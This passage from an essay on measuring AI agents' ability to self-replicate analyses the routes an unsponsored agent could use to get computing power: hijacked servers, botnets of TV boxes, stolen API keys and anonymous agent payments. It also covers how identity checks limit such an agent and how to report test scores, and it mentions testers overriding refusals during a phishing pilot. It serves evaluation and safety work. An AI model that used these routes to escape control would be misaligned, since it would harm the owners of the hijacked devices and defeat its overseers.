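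The targets were also unusually useful, because the researchers had deliberately rented every machine in the chain from a commercial provider with a data-centre processor big enough to run the model. An agent searching the internet would find many badly protected web servers, but few with such a processor. The test shows that an agent can obtain a machine without its own account, but only where somebody with an account has left a suitable machine exposed.

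An agent acting for a criminal avoids part of this problem, because the criminal can rent the first machine. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using agents to automate known techniques than about AI getting out of control. In that case, identity checks are an obstacle to the criminal, and whether the agent can pass them hardly matters.

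### Household devices

Some devices are easier to break into than company servers and much more numerous, but far less powerful. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) examines whether a model could spread across them. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, tested separately whether cheap hardware can run a useful model, whether a small model can set one up on unfamiliar hardware, and whether an agent can spread across a network.

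In the first experiment, the researchers split Gemma4-26B-A4B, a model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes. Tom's Hardware reports that the boxes cost about $55 each and together produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, the model would take nearly an hour to write a thousand words. The researchers had divided up the model and installed it themselves, according to *Claude团队又搞事*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The experiment therefore tested the hardware and not the agent.

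The second experiment used a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, which set up a working model on eight of nine types of hardware. When the model passed notes from one generation to the next, its success rate at this step rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, according to Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, an article on a Czech news site. The later steps can therefore become easier without any improvement in the model.

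The network experiment used eight emulated Android devices running on Google's cloud. In four of five trials, GLM-5.2 reached all eight and started a model on each. In the fifth, it reached seven. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because it was too large for the emulated devices, and the model it installed on them, Llama 3.1 8B, was far smaller. No other downloadable model that Zhou and Freeman tested completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it.

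That separate server weakens the claim that this route needs no account. A real agent of the same design would need at least 13 data-centre processors to run its model, and somebody would have to rent them or leave them open to theft. Tom's Hardware similarly notes that only models too big for the devices can yet complete the sequence reliably. Zhou and Freeman expect this gap to close quickly, with small models matching GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. But that performance was on simplified targets, and matching it would still be some way from spreading between devices in people's homes.

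The unlocked targets resemble some real devices. Volný reports that some cheap TV boxes leave the factory with a similar weakness, and criminals have already exploited such devices. A botnet (a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control) called Kimwolf infected more than two million of them at its peak. O'Reilly's objection about company monitoring applies less here, since hardly anyone monitors a TV box.

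Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Geo News that running a small model on cheap TVs is not a security crisis. He called the study an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". This is a fair judgement of the present danger, since Anthropic has not shown a model spreading between real consumer devices, but it is a weaker response to a forecast of what small models may do within months. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was more worried, because a system that spread without relying on a central service might be hard to contain. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the scenario was reasonable to consider but cautioned against treating it as a prediction.

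The main practical weakness of this route is that it is slow. According to Volný, setting up the smaller model on new devices took 28 to 51 hours, and setting up the larger one took 71 to 150 hours. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that such a network could still grow if each infected device infected enough others. But the devices would have to stay switched on long enough. If a model ran across 15 boxes with no spares, and each box had a 1% chance a day of being unplugged, the group would get through six days without an interruption only about 40% of the time.

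### How much computing power each route yields

An agent may be able to survive without an account but not grow into a serious threat. For example, Zhou and Freeman estimate that a botnet the size of Kimwolf, with two million devices, would run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, using 15 devices for each copy. According to 华尔街见闻, these copies would together produce about 80,000 tokens a second, roughly as many as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre processors.

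Even this estimate may be too high. It implies about 0.6 tokens a second for each copy, but the 15 boxes in the experiment produced 0.39. At the measured speed, the whole botnet would produce about 52,000 tokens a second, roughly as many as 26 processors.

Anyone with an accepted card and a sufficient quota could rent 40 processors at $1 an hour each, or $28,800 a month. An agent without an account would have to hijack two million devices to get the same output. That output would come from a huge number of very slow copies, which are poorly suited to sequential work such as writing and debugging a program. Hijacking has one advantage for the agent, since nobody could switch off all the devices at once.

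Stolen credentials can yield much more. The thief who took METR's key to a model developer's service used about $600,000 in credits in three weeks. Renting 40 processors for the same period at $1 an hour each would cost about $20,000. The comparison is rough, because the credits bought access to better models and their price covered more than hardware. Still, the one key was probably worth more to its thief than two million television boxes would be to an agent. The thief also didn't have to pass an identity check, because METR had already passed it.

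Some agents would need little more than an API key for a hosted language model. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an online essay, discusses agents such as OpenClaw, which consist of a small set of text files and an open-source program that sends requests to a language model. Such an agent can replicate without moving any weights, like the agent in ARC's 2023 scenario for GPT-4. This avoids the cost of hosting its own weights, but the essay accepts that it makes the agent more dependent on outside resources. The agent relies more on somebody's account with a company that hosts the model, and that company can cancel the key.

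Agents may also be able to replicate where the hardware is already in place. According to Albeu, Matthew Gray, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told TechCrunch that unauthorised copying may be more likely in an environment built to run powerful models. Inside an AI company, the servers and software are ready, and the agent may already have permission to use some of them. It would not have to open an account or pay a bill. The company's own security could stop it, for example if staff notice unexplained use of their processors.

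The evidence so far suggests that identity and payment checks do more to limit how much good computing power an independent agent could get than to stop it getting any. In tests, agents can already obtain badly protected machines, and the poorest consumer devices are plentiful. But most large collections of data-centre processors belong to companies that use them or rent them to identified customers. To use these processors, an agent has to pass the checks, steal access from somebody who has passed them, or already be inside one of these companies.

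### Payment systems built for agents

New payment systems could weaken identity and payment checks without any agent learning to pass them. One is x402, a protocol that Cloudflare and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched in September 2025. According to the news page of MEXC, another exchange, x402 builds payment into ordinary web requests. When an agent asks for data, computing power or access to a service, the seller's system responds with a price. MEXC presents the protocol as a financial system built for AI agents, but MEXC is a cryptocurrency business with a commercial interest in the idea.

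The protocol could help an agent that holds cryptocurrency. Currency News' *AI spending money* calls cryptocurrency a natural destination for agents seeking resources because it requires no bank account or identity check. But the agent would still have to earn the money and find a seller willing to rent large processors to an unidentified buyer. The protocol doesn't oblige sellers to accept a customer, and companies that rent out expensive machines have reasons to ask who is using them, however the customer pays. For example, victims of attacks may complain, and laws restrict who may buy advanced processors.

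The companies that build these systems also add controls. Coinbase's wallets for agents let developers set limits on spending and usage, according to DeFi Rate's *AI Agents Can Trade Markets While You Sleep*. These limits can restrain an agent that a company has deployed and given a wallet, but they wouldn't restrain one that created its own wallet with free software.

Agent payments have probably lowered the barrier to small purchases, such as data or a few requests to a hosted model. It is much less clear whether they have done so for renting the machines that replication requires. Cloudflare's arrangement with Stripe suggests they have not, since it still requires an identified person. If sellers of computing power start accepting anonymous payments on a large scale, an agent's failure at the AWS signup page will be much less reassuring.

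### Observations that would settle the question

Several kinds of evidence could show whether the checks are the bottleneck, and testers could gather only some of it themselves.

| Observation | Result suggesting that the checks are the bottleneck | Result suggesting that they are not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same agent, with and without a supplied account, free to choose its route on a closed network | Without the account it nearly always fails, and the records show it stopping at a card or identity check | It does almost as well by another route, or fails at the later steps either way |
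| Cloud providers' records of fraudulent signups | Few fraudsters get a large processor, and those who do soon lose it | Many get one and keep it for weeks |
| A survey of companies that rent out processors | Nearly all of them identify their customers | Many accept anonymous payment and have machines to spare |
| An agent's income with and without an account for receiving payments | It covers its rent only with the account | It covers its rent without the account, or fails to do so even with it |
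| A small model trying to spread across the kind of devices it runs on | It fails, or is too slow to do anything useful | It spreads and does useful work without a larger model's help |

The comparison in the first row is the easiest for testers to run, but its result depends on how realistically they build the alternatives. The agent will hardly need an account if they fill the network with unprotected servers that have powerful processors, but it will appear to need one badly if they leave out every poorly protected server. They would have to base the mix of servers on surveys of real machines.

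Providers' records would be more informative about the checks themselves. Fraud teams see large numbers of people trying to open accounts with false details and stolen cards, and they know how many succeed and how long the accounts last. That success rate would be a useful guide to what a capable AI agent could achieve, even though it comes from humans. Publishing these figures could help fraudsters, but providers could share them privately with an evaluator such as AISI.

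The survey of rental companies would need to be repeated because payment methods are changing quickly. It should record how many processors anonymous buyers can rent and at what price, as well as how many companies will rent to them. A single large provider that stopped asking for identification could supply enough processors for thousands of copies of an agent, whereas ten small firms with one spare machine each would do little to help it grow.

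If someone finds an agent running without a sponsor, investigators should try to establish how it got its first machines and who was paying for them. Copies running on processors the agent had rented with money it earned would be strong evidence that the checks had failed. Copies on hijacked devices would show that the agent had avoided the checks, and the amount of computing power it had gathered would show how much the checks still restricted it.

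## What a score shows and how to report it

A replication evaluation can produce a conditional score, which leaves out how the agent got its access, or an end-to-end score, which includes it. One multiplication connects them:

P(end to end) = P(access) × P(later steps | access)

P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given", so the last factor is the agent's success rate on the later steps among attempts where it got access. Testers who supply an account set P(access) to 1 and measure only the last factor.

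### A worked example

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent passes the signup in 2% of its attempts, and 60% of the attempts that pass go on to produce a working copy. The end-to-end score is 0.02 × 0.60 = 1.2%, or about one attempt in 83. Testers who can run only 50 attempts have to decide whether to supply the account.

| | 50 runs without credentials | 50 runs with credentials |
| --- | --- | --- |
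| Runs expected to reach the later steps | 1 | 50 |
| Successes expected | 0.6 | 30 |
| Chance of seeing no success at all | 55% | Practically zero |
| Factor the runs say most about | P(access) | P(later steps \| access) |

If the testers gave the agent no credentials, they would probably report a zero, and they couldn't tell this agent from one that doesn't know how to install a model. If they gave it credentials, they would learn the later-step rate fairly well, since 30 successes in 50 runs would put it between about 45% and 74% (a 95% range), but they would learn nothing about the 2%.

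Multiplying the rates gives the exact end-to-end score only if the later-step rate is measured on attempts in which the agent obtained its own access. Testers normally measure it on accounts they supplied, and the rate may differ if those accounts are better than the ones the agent obtains itself. If this agent's later-step rate were only 30% on accounts it had obtained, its end-to-end score would be 0.6%.

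A hidden common cause can instead make the product too low. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) give an extreme case in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, a statistical study of what can be concluded from failed runs. Suppose some condition, such as a browser that happens to work well with the sites involved, holds throughout 10% of an agent's attempts, and every step succeeds when it holds and fails when it doesn't. Testers who try two steps separately, starting fresh each time, will measure 10% for each and multiply to get 1%. The true end-to-end rate is 10%, because an agent that passes the first step always passes the second. Real cases are presumably milder, but Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a finding by Højmark and colleagues that combining estimates from separate steps can understate success on the whole task.

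### When failure is more informative than success

P(access) cannot exceed 1, so the end-to-end score cannot exceed the last factor. An agent that can't install a copy on an account it already holds will also fail if it has to open the account first. A success with supplied access is much less informative about the whole chain than a failure, because P(access) could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

| Result of 50 runs | End-to-end rate today | If signing up became easy |
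| --- | --- | --- |
| Account supplied, no successes | At most about 5.8% | Still at most about 5.8% |
| Account supplied, 30 successes | Anywhere from zero to about 74% | Up to about 74% |
| No account supplied, no successes | At most about 5.8% | Unknown, unless many runs got past the signup |
| No account supplied, one success | Between about 0.05% and 11% | Unknown, but probably higher |

Fifty failures in 50 runs put the same upper limit on an agent's current end-to-end success rate whether or not it was given an account. But if the agent had no account, that limit may no longer hold once signing up gets easier. If a better browser raised the invented agent's signup rate from 2% to 50%, its end-to-end score would rise from 1.2% to 30%. An agent that failed all 50 runs with an account would stay below 5.8% however easy signing up became, as long as nothing else about it changed.

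The conditional score is an upper limit only if all of these conditions hold:

- The supplied access is at least as good as access the agent would win for itself. A low spending cap, or a quota of zero on machines with graphics processors, can make an agent fail where it would otherwise have succeeded.
- The agent uses what it has, unlike the phishing agent in the 2023 pilot, which ignored its email address.
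- The testers measured the agent at its full ability.
- The agent has no other route.

Full ability is the hardest of these to establish. METR examined 152 failed GPT-4o runs and attributed 78 (51%) to mistakes that general improvements to the agent could plausibly fix, 68 to real limits of the model, and six to problems that would have needed task-specific fixes. Suppose a hypothetical agent fails 80 of 100 runs, half of them through fixable mistakes. If correcting the mistakes turned four in ten of those 40 runs into successes, as it did in METR's small patching experiment, the agent's score would rise from 20% to 36%. Kinniment and colleagues wrote that their results "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model".

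Other routes, such as breaking into a server or using a key to a hosted model, can make both access and the later steps easier. Fifty failures on a supplied cloud account therefore put an upper bound on the agent's success rate only for the cloud route.

### What a row of failures rules out

The 5.8% comes from a short calculation. If an agent's true success rate is p and its runs are independent, the chance that it fails all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

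p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent succeeds in none of 50 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true success rate is 5.8%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing at least one success in those runs would be more than 95%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same bound when there are more than about 20 runs.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
| --- | --- |
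| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 249 | 1.2% |

When a paper reports a score of zero, the true success rate could often be higher than readers might assume. The pilot by Kinniment and colleagues had 48 runs, which works out to one for each agent on each task, and a single failure is very weak evidence of an agent's success rate. Repeating the runs would have added little, because they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero, so a repeat would have gone much the same way. Their conclusion that the agents were far from ARA was still reasonable, because they based it on many different failures and on reading what went wrong in each.

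In its evaluation of GPT-4o, METR ran each agent ten times on each task, so an agent that never succeeded at a task could still have a true success rate as high as 26%. OpenAI recorded no successes in 100 trials on its replication tasks. If all the trials were attempts at one task, the true rate could be as high as 3.0%, which is more than twice the invented agent's 1.2%.

These limits also assume that testers chose the number of runs beforehand and counted all of them. A tester who keeps adding runs until the results look good enough, or who drops unfavorable runs, has weaker evidence than the formula suggests. Some exclusions are legitimate. METR reported excluding the fewer than 3% of runs that crashed for reasons unrelated to the agent.

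### From one attempt to many

A real agent isn't limited to one attempt. At a success rate of 1.2% per attempt, 100 independent attempts give it about a 70% chance (1 − 0.988^100) of succeeding at least once. An agent at the 5.8% limit would almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts, and a tester who sees all 50 runs fail still can't rule out such an agent.

The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is below 5% only if the success rate per attempt is below about 0.05%. To show that, testers would need roughly 5,800 failures in a row, which is practical on a mock signup site but hardly anywhere else.

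The 70% assumes that the attempts are independent, and often they won't be. An agent that lacks a valid card will do no better in 100 attempts than in one. The provider may also start to recognise the agent's attempts and block them. But an agent that keeps notes may improve, as the small model in Anthropic's device experiments did when it passed notes to the next generation. The figure is therefore a reference point, and a tester who uses it should say what the failed attempts had in common.

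An agent also doesn't need a new account for every copy. Suppose the invented agent keeps each account it opens and can try the later steps three times before the provider closes it. Its chance of at least one success on that account is about 94% (1 − 0.4^3) instead of 60%. Over 100 signup attempts, its chance of producing a copy rises from 70% to 85%. Each further try on the same account then has a 60% chance of producing another copy, because the agent has already passed the signup. The end-to-end score describes how likely the agent is to get started, but the conditional score is more informative about how fast it can multiply while the account lasts.

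How much progress the agent keeps after a failure can matter more than the score itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues analyzed a task of k steps, each with the same small success rate p, for an agent with a budget of B attempts at individual steps. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs k successes in a row, and its chance of finishing is roughly B × p^k. If it keeps every step it has passed, it needs only k successes in total, and its chance is roughly (Bp)^k / k!. These approximations hold when the chances involved are small.

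They then applied the method to published results from a task in another group's replication tests. Two Gemini models had each failed all ten unguided runs at each of the task's four milestones. The testers prepared the starting point for every run, which is a form of supplied access. At 97.5% confidence, the worst case for a complete run is that the model has an 8.8% chance of passing each milestone.

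| What a failure costs the agent | Attempts for which the chance of finishing stays below 1% |
| --- | --- |
| All its progress | 169, or 185 by a more exact computer calculation |
| Only that attempt | 10 |

The same 40 failures therefore support a claim covering 185 attempts if the four successes must be consecutive, but only ten attempts if failures can come between them. At a success rate of 8.8% per step, the chance of four successes in a row is about one in 16,600, while the chance of four successes anywhere in ten attempts is about 0.8%. An agent trying to replicate probably falls between these cases, because it would keep its wallet and open accounts after a failed installation but could lose an account during an installation.

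The calculation assumes that a model does no better from a position it reached by itself than from a prepared one, that it cannot bypass the milestones, and that no hidden cause links its attempts. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues tested none of these assumptions and acknowledge that the record can't confirm them.

### Testing in stages

Testers don't have to choose between a test with credentials and a test without them. The middle position is to measure each factor where it is safe to do so:

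1. Test the later steps with supplied access.
2. Test the signup separately, in simulation, on a mock site.
3. Run the whole chain where the provider, and anyone else the agent would deal with, has consented.

Testing with supplied access first saves work. If an agent fails all 50 of these runs, and the conditions for an upper limit hold, its end-to-end rate is below 5.8% and testers have little reason to involve a provider. If it succeeds in most of them, the main uncertainty is whether it can sign up by itself, and testers should spend the rest of their budget on that.

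In 50 mock signups, the invented agent would pass about once, which puts its true signup rate between 0.05% and 11%. Multiplying that by the 45% to 74% range for the later steps gives an end-to-end rate between about 0.02% and 8%. With ten passes in 500 mock signups, the signup range narrows to between 1% and 3.7%, and the end-to-end range to between about 0.4% and 2.7%. Adding 450 runs of the later steps instead would have barely narrowed the end-to-end range.

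For a record containing only failures, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues found that testers should instead divide their runs equally among the steps if every step is hard and each failure erases all the agent's progress. When part of the task is so easy to retry that the agent will almost certainly get through it, runs on that part add almost nothing.

A mock score is only as realistic as the mock site, so a single end-to-end figure would look more precise than it is. Testers can vary the signup checks and report a score for each version. Suppose the agent passes 80% of signups that ask only for an email address, 20% when the site adds a phone code, and 2% when it adds a card. If it completes the later steps 60% of the time, its end-to-end scores are 48%, 12% and 1.2%. Readers who think an agent could find a provider that doesn't ask for a card can use the 12% figure, and the tester doesn't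 have to decide which provider is typical.

Fifty whole-chain runs are too few to measure a success rate of about 1%, since they would produce 0.6 successes on average. They are more useful as a check on the other stages. If the agent passes a real signup in 10 of 50 runs (20%) after passing 2% of the time on the mock site, the mock site was too hard. Whole-chain runs can also reveal a route that nobody thought to include in the separate tests.

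Testers can use the closed network to check whether agents do as well with accounts they open themselves as with accounts they are given. Each time an agent opens a mock account, testers can save the state of the network and start 20 new runs from it. If agents succeed in 60% of runs with supplied accounts but only 30% with accounts they opened, the supplied accounts overstated the success rate by 30 percentage points. The comparison would also show whether agents do better with accounts they opened, which could happen if agents that get through a signup are also better at the rest of the task.

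Critics of supplied credentials could rightly object that the real signup rate is the number that matters and that two of the three stages don't measure it. Staging can't fix this while false signups are off limits without consent. But it limits the guesswork to one factor and shows how much the answer depends on that factor. A test without credentials on one provider's page would give a more realistic number for that page but leave the later steps almost unmeasured.

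### What official guidance asks testers to disclose

In Europe, the main document is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its safety chapter is meant to help developers of the most capable models show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess several specified risks, including loss of control, and the Code lists self-replication as one way this could arise. They must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, with all evaluation results relevant to understanding these risks. For each evaluation, the report must describe the tasks, how the developer ran and scored them, and how it brought out the model's abilities.

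These reporting rules don't mention credentials. The "access and other resources" they cover are those that evaluation teams received, not those that the teams gave the agent. An account given to the agent falls under the general duty to describe how the evaluation was run.

The glossary in the European Commission's Code suggests that developers can show external validity, meaning that results carry over to the world outside the test, by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. For internal validity, meaning that the result is accurate within the test, it suggests disclosing the environment's settings and repeating the evaluation with individual parts changed. A developer could do the latter by running the same task with and without a supplied account. But the glossary offers these measures only as examples, so a developer could follow the Code without doing any of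 them.

Developers must also include at least five randomly chosen records from each relevant evaluation. These would help a reader spot a supplied account, because the agent's instructions would normally mention it, but they would help much less with rare successes. If the invented agent ran without credentials, there would be a 90% chance that none of the five records showed it getting past the signup. The Code partly deals with this by also requiring any individual record that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

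Signatories must also update their report when something happens that materially undermines the external validity of their evaluations. If a large cloud provider began opening accounts for unidentified agents, that would arguably require an update from any developer that had relied on failed signups for reassurance. The public may see little of these updates, because developers have to publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

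The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the Code's appendix on eliciting a model's capabilities. Signatories must use methods that minimise the risk of underestimating the model, and that match both the abilities of people who might misuse it and the way it is likely to be used. This favours supplying an account whenever the threat model includes a person who could easily open one. But the summary's examples concern computing power, tools, fine-tuning and prompts, so applying the rule to accounts is an interpretation.

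International guidance for outside testers is more useful on separating the scores. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US. It recommends that testers define precisely what they are measuring before they start, state what they have left out, and measure the components of an ability separately, or at least avoid mixing them up. In a replication evaluation, testers following this advice would not average signups and installations into one number. If testers change their procedure after seeing early results, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the scores. Under this guidance, a team that supplied an account only after watching its agent fail to open one would have to say so.

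The network based its guidance on AI 800-2, a document from the US standards institute NIST, and took three design principles from it: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use as far as practical, and costs should stay under control. Supplying accounts makes results easier to compare and costs easier to control, but makes realistic conditions harder to achieve. The guidance does not cover tests of agents in detail, or how to interpret results. It refers testers to AI 800-2 and METR's example protocol for questions such as how to configure an agent's scaffolding and its closed test environment.

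RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) divides its suggestions into design, implementation, execution and documentation. Supplied access affects all four, so a tester who first considers it when writing up the results is too late to choose a fair budget or a comparison run.

Company safety policies give replication scores less weight than these documents might suggest. Under the Anthropic and OpenAI policies that Air and colleagues describe, a replication score of 60% would not by itself trigger stricter safeguards or stop a launch, however testers measured it. It could still affect the broader judgement about loss of control that any signatory of the EU Code has to make.

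The Code also lets signatories define the risk levels at which they must act. These levels must be measurable, and they usually describe what a model can do. A level worded as "can replicate autonomously" is not measurable until the developer says whether the agent starts with an account. Otherwise, two developers could test identical agents and reach opposite conclusions about whether the agents had crossed it.

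### A reporting form

None of this guidance gives testers a standard way to describe the access they give an agent. The form below would fit on one page. Its example column uses the invented agent from earlier.

| Item | Example entry |
| --- | --- |
| Supplied, and by whom | One cloud account per run, opened by the testers in their organisation's name, with a $100 limit and quota for one large processor |
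| Steps this removed | Getting money; opening an account; raising the quota |
| Simulated | Nothing in the runs with supplied access. The signup ran on a mock site with email, phone and card checks |
| Interventions | Testers overrode four refusals in three runs and gave no hints |
| Conditional score | 30 of 50 (60%, with a 95% range of 45% to 74%) |
| Signup score | 10 of 500 on the mock site (2%, with a 95% range of 1% to 3.7%) |
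| End-to-end score | Not measured. The product of the two scores is 1.2%, if the mock site is realistic and supplied accounts work like self-won ones |
| Attempts | Numbers fixed beforehand; no runs excluded; the agent kept nothing between runs |
| Claim supported | The agent can often install and start a copy on a cloud account that somebody else opened and paid for |
| Not tested | Earning money; keeping copies running after the $100 is spent; other routes to a machine |

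The entry on interventions should state how many there were and of what kind. In the phishing run that Kinniment and colleagues describe in detail, overseers overrode ten refusals, about 6% of the agent's actions, and once scrolled a page because a fault in the browser tool prevented the agent from typing. They also approved every action it took on the web. If a report said only "with human oversight", readers couldn't tell whether the overseers had guided the agent, overridden its refusals or simply watched.

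Without the "if" in the end-to-end entry, the 1.2% looks like a measurement, and a reader could reasonably use it to calculate a 70% chance of replication in 100 attempts. Testers who have run the whole chain should put that result in the same row, with the number of runs, and keep it separate from the product.

A bad report of the same result would be:

> The agent successfully self-replicated in 60% of trials.

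The number is correct, but a reader would take it to cover the whole chain. A better version is:

> We gave the agent a funded cloud account that we had opened, and it installed and started a working copy of itself in 30 of 50 runs. In a separate simulation, it completed 10 of 500 signups that required email, phone and card checks. We did not test whether it could earn money, pass a real provider's checks or keep its copies running.

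If there is room for only one sentence, as in a headline or an abstract, the first is enough because it includes both the condition and the number.

Failures need the same care. Suppose the testers had run the agent 50 times without credentials and seen no successes. They could write that no run succeeded and that this is consistent with a success rate of up to 5.8% per attempt, rather than claim that the model cannot replicate itself. They could add that 49 of the 50 runs ended at the signup, so the test showed almost nothing about what the agent would do with an account.
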